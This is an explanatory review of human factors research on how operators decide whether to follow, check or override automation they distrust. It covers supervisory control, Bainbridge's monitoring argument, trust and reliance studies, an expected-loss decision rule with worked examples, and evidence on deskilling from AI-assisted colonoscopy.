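# How operators choose between following automation and overriding it when they do not trust it

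## The operator's problem: a decision that cannot be understood

Automation is a machine or program that selects information, makes decisions or carries out actions that a person could otherwise perform. In power stations, cockpits, air traffic control rooms and hospitals, and more recently in offices that use AI systems, a human operator usually supervises the automation and has the authority to step in. Since the 1970s, researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, have asked when operators let an automated decision stand, when they replace it with their own, and how far trust explains the choice. The choice is hard when the operator cannot reconstruct the reasoning behind a decision and its result looks doubtful.

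*Staying on Top of Automation* (Daeunert, 2024) describes such a case. Sebastian Daeunert was an air traffic controller for 15 years and later safety manager of Frankfurt Tower. He imagines a control centre that adopts new software, though it could equally be a railway operations room or an intensive care unit. The developers have listened to the operators, the tests have gone well, and the staff have been trained thoroughly. The system works flawlessly for months, then recommends an action that could lead to disaster.

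If things go wrong, an operator who followed the recommendation will have to explain why a competent, expensively trained person did not recognise the error, and one who overrode it will have to explain why they ignored a system that management installed for exactly this purpose. An operator whose override turns out well may be praised. Others judge the decision after the outcome is known, but the operator has to make it beforehand. Daeunert's readers know that the recommendation is dangerous, while the operator has only a feeling that something is off, against months of evidence that the system gets things right. Newer staff, who have never worked without the system, may have the same feeling and still not know what else to do.

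### Supervisory control, and why a person stays in charge

This kind of work is called supervisory control. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, the report of a workshop for the US National Research Council, took the term from the way a manager deals with staff. The manager gives general directions, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and report back a summary of the results. In the strict sense, the subordinate is a computer that closes a control loop by reading its sensors, acting on the process, then reading the sensors again and correcting itself. The person sets the starting conditions and adjusts them now and then. More broadly, the term also covers computers that only condense data for a display, or that turn a command into detailed actions without immediate feedback.

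Sheridan and Hennessy divide the supervisor's work into a cycle of five steps: planning, instructing the computer, monitoring what it does, intervening when necessary, and learning from the result. In *Automation*, Sheridan counts six because he lists diagnosing problems separately. In both versions, the supervisor acts on the process only intermittently and sees it only through the computer. The supervisor cannot be aware of everything happening in a complex system at once, and might be unable to weigh all the relevant factors even with all the information.

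One reason to put operators in charge of a machine that makes better decisions than they do is that the machine decides better only in some conditions. In 1984 Sheridan and Hennessy reported the prevailing belief that, for most complex processes, people were far better than any computer at finding the best course of action in non-routine circumstances, partly because engineers could not quantify the criteria for a good outcome. Nuclear plants divided the work accordingly. Electronics triggered the emergency safeguards in extreme conditions, while people took the follow-up actions and handled the less threatening failures entirely. The operator also serves as a backup in case the automation fails or encounters something nobody anticipated.

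*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gives less flattering reasons for keeping a human operator. Designers who try to eliminate the operator still leave behind the tasks they could not think how to automate, so the job can become an arbitrary collection of leftovers. Some modes of operation are not worth the cost of automating, and the public will not accept high-risk systems with no human component. The European Union's AI Act now also mandates human oversight that includes the ability to override a system or disregard its output (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*).

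### Bainbridge's argument about monitoring

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about process plants, where an operator watches the automatic control and takes over in abnormal conditions. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear station had led managers, designers and regulators to call for removing operators from such systems altogether. In *Ironies of Automation*, a tribute that borrows her title, Strauch lists her paper among those that explained why this would make matters worse, and judges the problems still unresolved more than three decades later. Much of her paper concerns the takeover itself, including the loss of manual skill in people who no longer practise it. Her separate argument about monitoring applies even to an operator whose only duty is to watch the automation and call someone else if it goes wrong.

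Vigilance experiments dating back to 1950 had shown that after about half an hour, even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on a source where very little happens. A reliable automatic system is such a source, so designers have to use an alarm to monitor it. But then somebody must notice when the alarm is not working, and operators are no better at that. Making them keep a written log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

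Even an alert operator must know what correct behaviour looks like to judge whether the automation is behaving correctly. In a batch process, where temperatures and pressures have to follow a set path over time, that takes special training or special displays. A deeper difficulty is that if engineers can fully specify a decision, a computer can make it faster than a person, taking more dimensions into account and applying more exact criteria. A person therefore can't check in real time that the computer is following its rules, because that would mean doing the same calculation at the same pace. The operator can only judge, at what Bainbridge calls a meta-level, whether the computer's decisions seem "acceptable".

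If management brought in the computer because human judgement and intuitive reasoning were not adequate for the task, then the operator must judge whether its decisions are acceptable using the same faculty that management found inadequate. A decision that looks wrong may be wrong, or it may be right for reasons the operator cannot see, as one would expect now and then from a machine that decides better than people do. Bainbridge concludes that the human monitor has "an impossible task".

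Daeunert's operator faces only the second half of this. The operator is already looking at the recommendation on the screen but has no standard to judge it by, so shorter shifts or louder alarms would change nothing.

The experimental evidence is stronger on monitoring automation and taking over from it than on judging its decisions. Strauch cites an experiment by Wickens and Kessel in which operators detected failures better when they controlled a system by hand than when they monitored automation. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues describe their meta-analysis of 18 studies. A higher degree of automation ("DOA") improved routine performance and reduced workload, but when the automation failed, people with more of it performed worse and had a poorer grasp of the current situation. The "lumberjack effect" is named after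 the idea that taller trees fall harder.

Few of those 18 studies involved professionals in realistic settings. Jamieson and Skraaning later tested crews of trained operators in a nuclear plant simulation, with a computerised aid for working through procedures, and found no such penalty. Wickens and colleagues object that the aid itself kept working in that experiment, and that the failure was a plant valve that did not close. They add that there were only eight crews in each condition, and that the operators' own ratings did show the expected trend. The objection about the valve seems sound, since an aid that keeps working through a plant fault might well help people manage it. Even so, the effect remains undemonstrated among experts in complex real work, and Wickens and colleagues accept that the question is open.

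Mitchell and colleagues have since applied this argument to AI agents, programs that carry out many steps towards a goal with little human direction. These agents produce intermediate actions and outputs faster than their users can meaningfully review them. The open-ended text or code they deliver also often has no single correct answer to check against, whereas Bainbridge's operator could at least assume that the computer had definite rules.

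### Where the argument is weaker

"Impossible" is too strong as a general verdict, and Bainbridge's own paper gives some exceptions. Her claim about checking applies to decisions made in real time. If a process can be left alone for several minutes, she notes, the operator can use that time to work out what is happening and then shut it down by hand. Failures that develop within seconds, as in a pressurised-water reactor, need a reliable automatic response, and if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant. She also observes that people who are free of time pressure "can be impressive problem solvers". The argument therefore applies most strongly to fast decisions, and much less to a recommendation that can wait a few hours.

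Bainbridge's argument is also weaker where the result is easy to inspect. She treats checking as going over the computer's decision again, but a person can often recognise a bad result without being able to produce a good one. In Sheridan and Hennessy's simplest example of supervisory control, a lift operator sees a passenger about to step in and presses the button to reopen the closing doors. The operator doesn't need to know about the relays behind the doors. When a computer guards against human error, Bainbridge says it is usually better to check the effects of an action, because this requires no assumptions about the strategy behind it. The same reasoning holds when a person guards against a computer's errors.

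Inspection is limited to gross errors that show in time. An air traffic controller can see that two aircraft are on course to meet, but would find it much harder to see whether a proposed route is slightly worse than another. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it, so that the trend becomes visible only when it is already out of control.

Bainbridge's argument is also conditional on human judgement being inadequate. Firms also automate to save labour or gain speed at tasks that people do perfectly well, and in those cases the operator's opinion is worth considering. Even where the computer is better on average, the operator may have information it lacks, such as that work is in progress on a pump its sensors report as available. The operator then has to decide whether today is one of the exceptions, which is still difficult but more manageable than judging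 the computer's reasoning in general.

Designers can also make decisions easier to check, but they lose some of the performance that justified the automation. Bainbridge writes that if people must monitor the details, the computer has to use methods and criteria they can follow, and work at a rate they can keep up with, even when this is not the most technically efficient method. Otherwise, an operator who disagrees with the computer cannot trace back through its steps to find where the disagreement begins.

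### Trust and reliance

When operators cannot verify a decision, trust is one possible basis for choosing whether to follow it. *Trust in automation*, a widely used review by Lee and See, defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help a person achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Someone who can verify every step, or who loses nothing if the machine errs, has little need for trust.

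Other writers have defined trust as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable, or even as the state of being vulnerable. Lee and See distinguish trust from both, using a scheme from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances allow. In this scheme, trust is an attitude, and reliance, which means letting the automation decide or act, is a behaviour. Trust guides reliance but does not determine it. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to engage it, or find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Reliance also depends on workload and on self-confidence, the operator's belief in their own ability to do the task by hand.

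The distinction matters in practice because an observer sees only the behaviour. Daeunert's operator might follow the recommendation because they trust the system, or they might deeply distrust it and follow it anyway because they have no alternative. More information about the system's reliability could change the operator's mind in the first case but would do little in the second. Bainbridge quotes Sinaiko's observation that people let a computer do most of the task assignment when loads were light but overrode it much more often when loads were heavy. She took this to show that operators' perception of the computer's abilities is important. That may be right, but the workload also changed, and the behaviour alone is not enough to separate the effects of perception and workload.

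Sheridan and Hennessy stress that operators act on how trustworthy they perceive automation to be, regardless of how trustworthy it actually is. They cite a study in which relative novices handed a task to a computer algorithm even though readily available evidence showed that they could do it better and faster themselves.

### Misuse, disuse and the three options

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley named two ways of getting reliance wrong, and the field still uses their terms. Misuse is over-reliance on automation, which can lead operators to monitor poorly or make biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation, often because of false alarms. They also described abuse, in which designers and managers automate functions without due regard for the effect on the people who must work with the result. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew did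 not intervene for 24 hours while a faulty navigation system took the ship off course and aground. They illustrate disuse with paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

*A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) defines over-reliance and under-reliance by comparison with what a rational decision maker would do. Disuse is failing to rely on the automation when relying on it would bring the larger gain or the smaller loss, and misuse is relying on it when ignoring it would. This standard is better for judging a general habit than a single decision, because an operator who follows a system with an excellent record, and sees no sign that today is different, acts reasonably even if the system is wrong that day. To follow the automation's right decisions and override its wrong ones, the operator must be able to tell them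 apart case by case. Calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches what the automation can do overall, does not provide that ability by itself.

An operator can follow the automation's decision, override it, or check it. Sheridan and Hennessy describe how an operator who doubts the automation first spends more time checking its lower-level functions and, beyond some point, prefers to do the task by hand. Lee and See warn that treating reliance as either on or off is a simplification. A pilot, for example, can leave the autopilot engaged and change one setting. Checking can include calling a more experienced colleague. Overriding can include shutting the process down, which is easy in some plants but not an option for an aircraft in the air.

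Checking the automation when in doubt is sometimes prudent, but it takes attention from the task itself. Bainbridge reports a study by Ephrath in which performance was worse with the computer's help than without it, because the operators made the decisions themselves anyway and checking the computer added to their work.

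## When following, overriding or checking is the best choice

Whether checking is worth the effort depends on how likely the operator and the automation each are to be wrong, and how serious each mistake would be. It was not worth the effort for Ephrath's operators. When an operator cannot check, the same factors determine whether to follow or override. In decision theory, the best option is the one with the smallest expected loss, which is the severity of each possible mistake multiplied by its probability, then added together.

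### The rule for a disagreement

Suppose the operator has reached a view of their own, and it differs from the automation's. Let p be the chance that the automation is right and q the chance that the operator is right, given that they disagree. Following does harm only if the automation is wrong, and overriding does harm only if the operator is wrong. The operator should therefore follow if

(1 − p) × cost of wrongly following ≤ (1 − q) × cost of wrongly overriding

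and override otherwise. If taking over is laborious, the labour belongs on the override side as well, because the operator has to do it whether or not they turn out to be right.

Checking takes time or effort, or delays action, and it might not settle whether the automation is right. It is the best choice if the loss from checking itself, plus the expected loss that remains after the operator acts on the result, is less than the expected loss from the better of following and overriding without a check.

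Under the rule, overriding can be the best choice even when the automation is probably right. If wrongly following it could cause a collision and wrongly overriding it would cause a ten-minute delay, a small chance that the automation is wrong is enough to justify overriding.

The chances p and q also differ from the overall accuracy of the operator and the automation. An operator who knows that a system is right in 95% of cases cannot use 95% in the rule, because the disagreement is evidence that this case may be one of the other 5%.

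### A worked example

Take a question with a yes or no answer, such as whether a valve has failed. The automation is right in 95% of cases and the operator in 85%, and their errors are independent, so a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other neither more nor less likely. In 10,000 cases, one would expect:

- both to be right in 8,075
- only the automation to be right in 1,425
- only the operator to be right in 425
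- both to be wrong in 75

When the operator and the automation are both wrong about a yes/no question, they give the same answer. They therefore disagree only in the 1,425 cases where the automation alone is right and the 425 where the operator alone is right, which together make up 18.5% of all cases. The automation is right in 77% of these disagreements.

When the operator and the automation disagree, one of them must be right, so the best choice depends on comparing two ratios. Overriding is better only if wrongly following the automation does more than 1,425/425, or about 3.35, times as much harm as wrongly overriding it.

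If either error causes a loss of 100, following has an expected loss of 23 and overriding one of 77. A perfect check would prevent both errors, so it is worth up to 23. It is worth more when the choice between following and overriding is closer. If wrongly following causes a loss of 335 and wrongly overriding still causes a loss of 100, both options have an expected loss of about 77, and a perfect check is worth up to that much.

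Checking is worth far less when the operator and the automation agree. Both are then wrong in 75 of 8,150 cases, or 0.9%, and a perfect check is worth less than 1. Disagreement is therefore a good trigger for a check, but operators can only disagree after working out their own answer.

An operator who always follows the automation errs in 5% of cases, and one who overrides it at every disagreement errs in 15%, the same rate as without the automation. An operator with perfect discrimination would pick the right side in every disagreement and err only in the 0.75% of cases where the operator's own judgement and the automation are both wrong. If each error costs 100, the operator's involvement can save at most 4.25 per case on average compared with always following. Letting the automation run without a second opinion is cheaper unless that saving covers the cost of the operator's own judgement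 in all 10,000 cases and of any checks.

### Shared errors and time pressure

Assuming that errors are independent can overstate the value of the operator's judgment, because people and machines may read the same faulty sensor or find the same cases hard. The table keeps the automation's accuracy at 95% and the cost of either error at 100, and varies the rest. In the second row, the operator and the automation are both wrong in 3% of cases instead of 0.75%. In the third, the errors are independent again, but haste has reduced the operator's accuracy to 70%.

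| Situation | Share of cases with disagreement | Automation right when they disagree | Cost ratio above which overriding pays | Most a perfect check is worth | Errors left with perfect discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors, operator 85% accurate | 18.5% | 77% | 3.35 | 23 | 0.75% |
| Shared errors, operator 85% accurate | 14% | 86% | 6 | 14 | 3% |
| Independent errors, operator 70% accurate | 32% | 89% | 8.1 | 11 | 1.5% |

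Errors shared by the operator and the automation are harmful mainly because they go unnoticed. When both reach the same wrong answer, the operator sees no reason to check it, and skill at judging who is right in a disagreement does not help. If the operator shared all of the automation's errors, the automation would be right whenever they disagreed, and overriding it could only do harm.

*Systems with Human Monitors*, a signal detection analysis, treats the person and the automated monitor as two noisy, partly correlated channels. Designers usually set the automated monitor's threshold to give the best balance of detections and false alarms for the machine alone. The analysis shows that this setting is not the best once a person responds to the alarms, and that the whole system's performance depends heavily on how the threshold interacts with the person's monitoring strategy.

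Time pressure makes the operator's opinion less reliable and checking less worthwhile. If each minute of delay adds a loss of 5, a perfect check that takes five minutes adds 25, which is more than the 23 it could prevent in the first row. If the automated decision takes effect once a deadline passes, a check that runs past the deadline has the same result as following the automation.

Information that only the operator has can reverse the choice. Suppose that, when the operator and the automation disagree, work on a pump is ten times as likely to be in progress if the automation is wrong as if it is right. An operator who knows that such work is in progress should divide the odds that the automation is right by ten, from 3.35 to 1 to about 1 to 3. The automation is then 25% likely to be right, and the operator should override it if wrongly following it would do as much harm as wrongly overriding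 it.

Daeunert's operator has only a feeling that something is off. The value of that feeling depends on the same kind of ratio, namely how much more often it occurs with bad recommendations than with good ones. After months of flawless operation, hardly anyone would have the data to estimate that ratio.

### Checks that do not help

A check is useful only if its result could change what the operator does. Reading the sensor that misled the automation gives the same result whether or not the automation's decision is right, so the expected loss stays at 23 and the operator has wasted the effort.

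A partly informative check can be worthless too. If a check identifies the right side 90% of the time, an operator who acts on it has an expected loss of 10, which makes the check worth up to 13. If it is right only 75% of the time, it is less reliable than the automation, which is right in 77% of disagreements. The automation is then slightly more likely to be right even when the check contradicts it. If both errors are equally harmful, the operator should follow the automation whatever the check shows, so the check is not worth any delay. It would become useful if wrongly following were the more harmful error, because weaker evidence would then justify an override.

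Checking helps only if the operator takes in what the check reveals. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, tested 56 engineering students who supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. For 42 of them, a computerised aid diagnosed each fault. These students could verify most diagnoses by opening two to four readings. The researchers had warned them that the aid was not perfect and told them to check it before ordering a repair.

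After about two hours of correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one, and 18 of its 42 users followed it. In the group without an aid, 13 of 14 diagnosed the same fault correctly. Eleven of the 18 had opened every reading they needed to see that the aid was wrong. They spent no longer on each reading than when the aid was right, whereas the participants who caught the error slowed down. Manzey and colleagues suggest that the eleven looked at the readings without taking them in, so the effort of checking did not help them catch the error.

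In a second experiment, with 88 students, the simulation stopped just after the decision and participants were asked what they had looked at and seen. The results suggest that some people make the same error through inattention, others because they skip part of the check, and others because they notice the contradiction but follow the aid anyway.

Participants in the first experiment also saved effort, in part sensibly. Over time, they stopped opening readings that were useful but not essential, while still opening about 93% of the essential ones. But they completed fewer of the necessary steps when verifying a diagnosis also required intervening in the system (91%) than when it required only two readings (98%). The group with the most automated aid was the most likely to skip those interventions. Designers can make checking easier, for example by showing the relevant evidence beside the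 recommendation, but someone still has to examine it.

### Choosing between a person and a machine in advance

An operator facing a disagreement can compare two answers, but a designer has to assign the job of detecting failures to the person or the automation before either has given one. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, apply expected-value theory to that choice. Their criterion requires the probability of a miss and of a false alarm for both the person and the automation. It also requires the prior probability of failure, the losses from wrong decisions and the gains from right ones, all of which are the same whichever one does the job.

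Counting only the costs of errors, the expected loss for each candidate is

P(failure) × P(miss) × cost of a miss + P(no failure) × P(false alarm) × cost of a false alarm

and the designer picks the candidate with the lower figure.

For example, suppose that one case in 1,000 is a failure. The automation misses 1% of failures and raises a false alarm in 2% of normal cases, while the person misses 20% of failures and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of normal cases. The automation is the better choice only if a miss does more than about 100 times as much harm as a false alarm. If failures were ten times as common, the threshold would be about 10 times as much harm. Two plants with the same detector and the same error rates could therefore be right to make opposite decisions about using it.

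This treatment also separates misses from false alarms, which the 95% and 85% in the earlier example combine. The detector just described is right in 98% of all cases, but only about one in 21 of its alarms signals a real failure, because normal cases are so much more common. An operator who doubts one of its alarms is therefore far more likely to be right than the 98% suggests. An operator who suspects a failure while the detector is silent is much less likely to be right, because the detector is almost always correct when it is silent.

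A designer's decision to automate a task based on average performance does not mean that operators should never override the automation. When an operator and the automation disagree, the disagreement gives the operator information that the designer did not have. Sheridan and Parasuraman also discuss decision criteria other than expected value. Such criteria are useful partly because expected value treats a one-in-a-million chance of losing a million as equivalent to a certain loss of one, and few people responsible for a nuclear plant would treat them as equivalent.

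### What an override is worth in practice

The rule assumes that the operator's accuracy is fixed and that an operator who makes the right decision can also carry it out. Both assumptions may be wrong after long reliance on automation. If unaided accuracy fell from 85% to 80%, the cost ratio needed to justify an override would rise from 3.35 to 4.75.

Clumsy execution does the most harm when the operator has good reason to override. If an operator who is right still botches the manual work one time in five, and each failure causes the same loss as a wrong override, the expected loss from overriding in the original example rises only from 77 to 82, because most of it already came from the operator being wrong. With the evidence about the pump, where the operator was 75% likely to be right, it rises from 25 to 40.

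In Bainbridge's account of process plants, experienced operators move a process to a new level smoothly and with few adjustments, while inexperienced operators make it swing back and forth around the target. Physical skills fade without use, especially the sense of how large an adjustment to make and when, so a veteran who has spent years monitoring may now be inexperienced. Such an operator has to wait to see how the process responds to each action. If it responds badly, they cannot easily tell whether the plant is faulty or they misjudged the action. They are also likely to take over when something is wrong, which requires more skill than usual.

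Bainbridge adds that operators who control a process keep in mind an up-to-date picture of what it is doing and what it will do next. Building this picture takes time, and manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to do it. Someone who has to take over from automation at short notice has no such picture, and decides on minimal information until there has been time to look around and think. This makes an override less valuable even when the operator's manual skills are intact. Bainbridge bases her argument on what psychologists knew about skill and memory, with some evidence on how experienced and inexperienced operators differ. She did not measure how much skill operators lose.

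Manzey and colleagues measured performance after a return to manual control, though over hours instead of years. Their participants managed faults by hand for one 40-minute block, worked three blocks with or without an aid, then went back to manual control. Of the three aids, one only diagnosed the fault, another also recommended actions, and the third carried out the actions once the participant had confirmed them.

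Participants who had used an aid diagnosed faults by hand as accurately at the end as at the start, and somewhat faster. The only sign of a loss was in keeping the oxygen level within range. Groups that had kept carrying out the actions themselves improved at this, while the group whose aid had done it for them got slightly worse. Manzey and colleagues call these indications weak. The students had learned the task only the day before, so the result may reflect missed practice more than lost skill. Still, it suggests that the effect is specific to the part of the work people hand over to the aid.

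The meta-analysis of 18 studies behind the lumberjack effect, which Wickens and colleagues defend, supports the same conclusion with more data. It ranked the systems within each study by how much they automated and correlated the ranks with performance. More automation went with better routine performance (a correlation of 0.51) but worse performance once people had to resume the task by hand (−0.34). This manual performance was most likely to suffer when systems went from analysing information to selecting an action. Operators therefore tend to be more able to override a system that only presents a diagnosis than one that also recommends what to do. The correlations do not show how large the drop would be in a particular control room.

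In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) judged the evidence for the trade-off weak in complex work, which led them to the test with trained nuclear crews. In a separate reply to Kaber, another researcher, they doubt that anyone can deduce performance in a reasonably complex system from such data. In their view, simple and complex technologies differ in kind, and researchers should build principles from observations of complex work.

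### Endoscopists with and without AI

Field evidence on professionals is scarce, and one medical study has received most of the attention. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system for marking suspected growths on the screen during bowel examinations. The system then switched on or off automatically according to the date, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after.

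Budzyń and colleagues measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one precancerous growth or cancer. It fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for the patients' age and sex, the odds of a detection were still about 31% lower. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who are used to the AI become less motivated and less focused when working without it.

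The comparison was not randomised, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed capacity, and the centres' total examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London argues in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the extra workload could explain the drop. Osmani also doubts that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience would lose a skill within three months, and suggests they might only have changed their habits. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the patients before and after may have differed in ways the adjustment missed. The researchers also had no record of how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect how much they find.

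The study's results for examinations with AI are another reason for doubt. The detection rate in those examinations was 25.3%, also below the earlier 28.4%, although that difference could be due to chance. If only unaided work had suffered, we would expect the rate with AI to stay the same or rise. Busier clinics or different patients could explain a fall in both rates, but so could doctors becoming less careful overall. In a reply to letters about the study, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori call it hypothesis-generating and ask for trials to establish whether the effect is real.

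Later results have been more reassuring. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Among the six experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before AI and 27.2% after it, a difference well within chance. Among the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. After adjustment, their final rate was no different from their first, so they had apparently neither lost nor gained skill.

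The two studies do not necessarily contradict each other, because the Polish doctors were working with and without AI in the same months, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any effect may disappear once doctors stop using AI. If so, it would matter most to operators who rely on automation every day and occasionally have to override it, because they are more like the Polish doctors than the Norwegian ones.

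*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) covers doctors who alternated between working with and without AI. The study analysed 4,712 patients at a Japanese centre where half the examination rooms had AI. Over three years, detection without AI held steady, and doctors who had started with high detection rates improved. Doctors could have improved for other reasons in that time, which may have hidden a small loss of skill from using AI.

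*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about that study, points out that doctors working without AI found more large growths and more than twice the rate of invasive cancer. The letter attributes this to AI drawing attention to trivial growths at the expense of dangerous ones. If that is right, a stable detection rate could hide a change in what doctors look for. In the Polish study, by contrast, the number of advanced growths found per unaided examination did not change.

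Experienced doctors may be losing unaided skill in general, but this evidence does not prove it. Nor does it show whether pilots or plant operators lose skill, since their manual work depends more on timing and on knowing the current state of the process. An endoscopist without AI still performs the whole examination, while the operator of an automated plant might not touch the controls for months.

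### Keeping the override usable

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue in one of the letters about the Polish study that doctors may be shifting effort to other parts of the examination, a change they call skill reallocation. They consider it harmful only if institutions fail to preserve the abilities people need when the automation is absent or misleading. They propose that hospitals schedule regular work with the AI switched off and track performance with and without it separately. With separate records, operators could also put realistic figures into the rule instead of guessing how good they still are.

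Bainbridge had made a similar proposal for process plants, that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. If managers find that idea laughable, she wrote, they have to provide simulator practice. A primitive simulator can teach how a process behaves in general, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. For failures that leave some time, operators can rehearse a few manual responses until they are automatic. They can then override the automation and hold the process steady before they know what is wrong, which gives them time to check.

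Bainbridge argues that a plant should shut down automatically where doing so is simple and cheap, so that nobody has to rely on a skill they seldom use. Where it is not, she concludes that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to intervene and so get almost no practice.

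## How trust forms and tips the choice

To apply the rule for a disagreement, operators need to know how likely the automation is to be right and how likely they are to be right themselves, but few have the records to estimate either. Experiments since the 1980s suggest that they rely instead on their trust in the automation and their self-confidence in doing the task by hand. Much of the evidence comes from simulations of a plant that pasteurises milk or juice, in which the operator can choose between automatic and manual control.

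### Performance, process and purpose

Lee and See divide the information that supports trust into performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the automation does and how reliably it does it. Process is how the automation works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers made it and whether the operator is using it as they intended. A pilot can trust an autopilot because it has held its course for years (performance), because the pilot knows how it corrects an error (process), or because the pilot knows that its designers meant it for cruising flight (purpose).

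People also infer one basis for trust from another. An operator who sees a pump hold its flow rate may conclude that its control method is sound, and one who understands the method can guess how the pump will behave at a rate nobody has tried. If the guess is wrong, the operator's trust falls. Citing research on trust between people, Lee and See report that trust tends to be stable when it has several bases and can be fragile when it has only one. Daeunert's operator has seen months of good performance but cannot follow the system's reasoning, so one would expect that trust to break easily.

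An operator has some level of trust or distrust in automation before using it. That initial level depends on the system's reputation, gossip among colleagues, and how inclined the operator is to trust in general. This inclination matters most in ambiguous situations and less as the operator gains experience.

Researchers disagree about the order in which the bases of trust become important. Muir, a doctoral student in Neville Moray's group at Toronto, started from a theory of close relationships in which people first find a partner's actions predictable, then come to see the partner as dependable, and finally have faith in how the partner will behave in new situations. She expected trust in a machine to grow in the same order. Her predictability, dependability and faith roughly match Lee and See's performance, process and purpose, respectively.

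### The milk plant

Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*, tested this with a simulated milk plant. A pump sends raw milk from a vat through a heater to a valve. Milk at the right temperature goes to the output, overheated milk goes to waste, and underheated milk returns to the vat. The operator tries to produce as much pasteurised milk as possible. They set the heating by hand and can either set the pump rate themselves or leave it to an automatic controller.

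Muir and Moray made the pump deliver the wrong amount of milk or display the wrong rate, and either error could be constant or variable. The operators rated how much they trusted the pump. They also answered separate questions, such as whether they could predict its behaviour from moment to moment (predictability), count on it to do its job (dependability), and expect it to cope with other states of the system in future (faith).

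Operators' trust depended mainly on how competent they thought the automation was. Any sign of incompetence reduced their trust, even a fault that had no effect on the plant's overall performance. Operators used automation they trusted and monitored it less, and they preferred manual control to automation they distrusted. Faith best predicted overall trust at first, then dependability, and finally predictability, which was not the order Muir had expected. This order makes sense because a newcomer has no record of the machine's behaviour and has to rely on a general expectation.

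Distrust also spread from one component to another. *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems* (Kelly, Boardman and colleagues, 2003), a review for the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, explains that a faulty pump display lowered operators' trust in the same pump's control system, which was working well, but not in independent components. Kelly and colleagues warn that this spread can lead operators to monitor needlessly and override good decisions. Some of the distrust seems reasonable, though, because an operator who cannot believe the display has lost the easiest way to check the pump.

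### Trust compared with self-confidence

Operators may take over from automation they trust moderately if they expect to do better by hand, and they may leave automation they distrust running if they trust themselves even less. John Lee's doctoral thesis under Moray, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992), examined both trust and self-confidence through four experiments with a semi-automatic pasteurisation plant.

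In the first experiment, a fault's effect on trust was spread over several trials, which researchers call the inertia of trust. In the second, a statistical model that combined trust, self-confidence and each operator's individual bias accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variance in how much operators used the plant's three automatic controllers. The third experiment gave similar results with different faults, and the individual biases matched the operators' general attitudes to automation. In the fourth, operators monitored automation more often when they did not trust it, as Muir and Moray had found.

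These percentages overstate how much trust and self-confidence explain. Gao and Lee (2006) report in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation* that use of automatic control in this statistical model also depended on how much the operator had used it before. If people tend to stay with whatever they are doing, previous use will predict later use well, whatever their reasons.

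Kelly and colleagues write that operators lose trust when the system appears to make mistakes, such as a false diagnosis, and lose self-confidence when they have accidents. In their summary of the statistical model, operators start a session with a certain level of each, and after that only the one or two most recent experiences matter. In the framework by Dzindolet and colleagues, people make a similar comparison between how reliable they think the aid is and how reliable they think they are.

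Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan (2000), in *The dynamics of trust*, tested how far theories about trust between people apply to machines. In two experiments using simulated process control, operators could hand tasks to automation or to a human partner. Trust was related to delegation in the same way with both, though less strongly with a human partner. Delegation to a human partner, but not to automation, also depended on how trustworthy operators thought they appeared to the partner.

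### Staying with manual control when it fails

Lee and Moray (1992), in *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process*, concluded that operators were biased towards persisting with manual control. Operators switched to manual when faults made automatic control impossible, but very few switched to automatic when disturbances interfered with manual control. Some kept going by hand even when this led to a catastrophic failure. Effort was not the reason, because engaging the automation took the same number of keystrokes as a manual command. If operators simply compared trust with self-confidence, they should have left either mode of control when it was failing.

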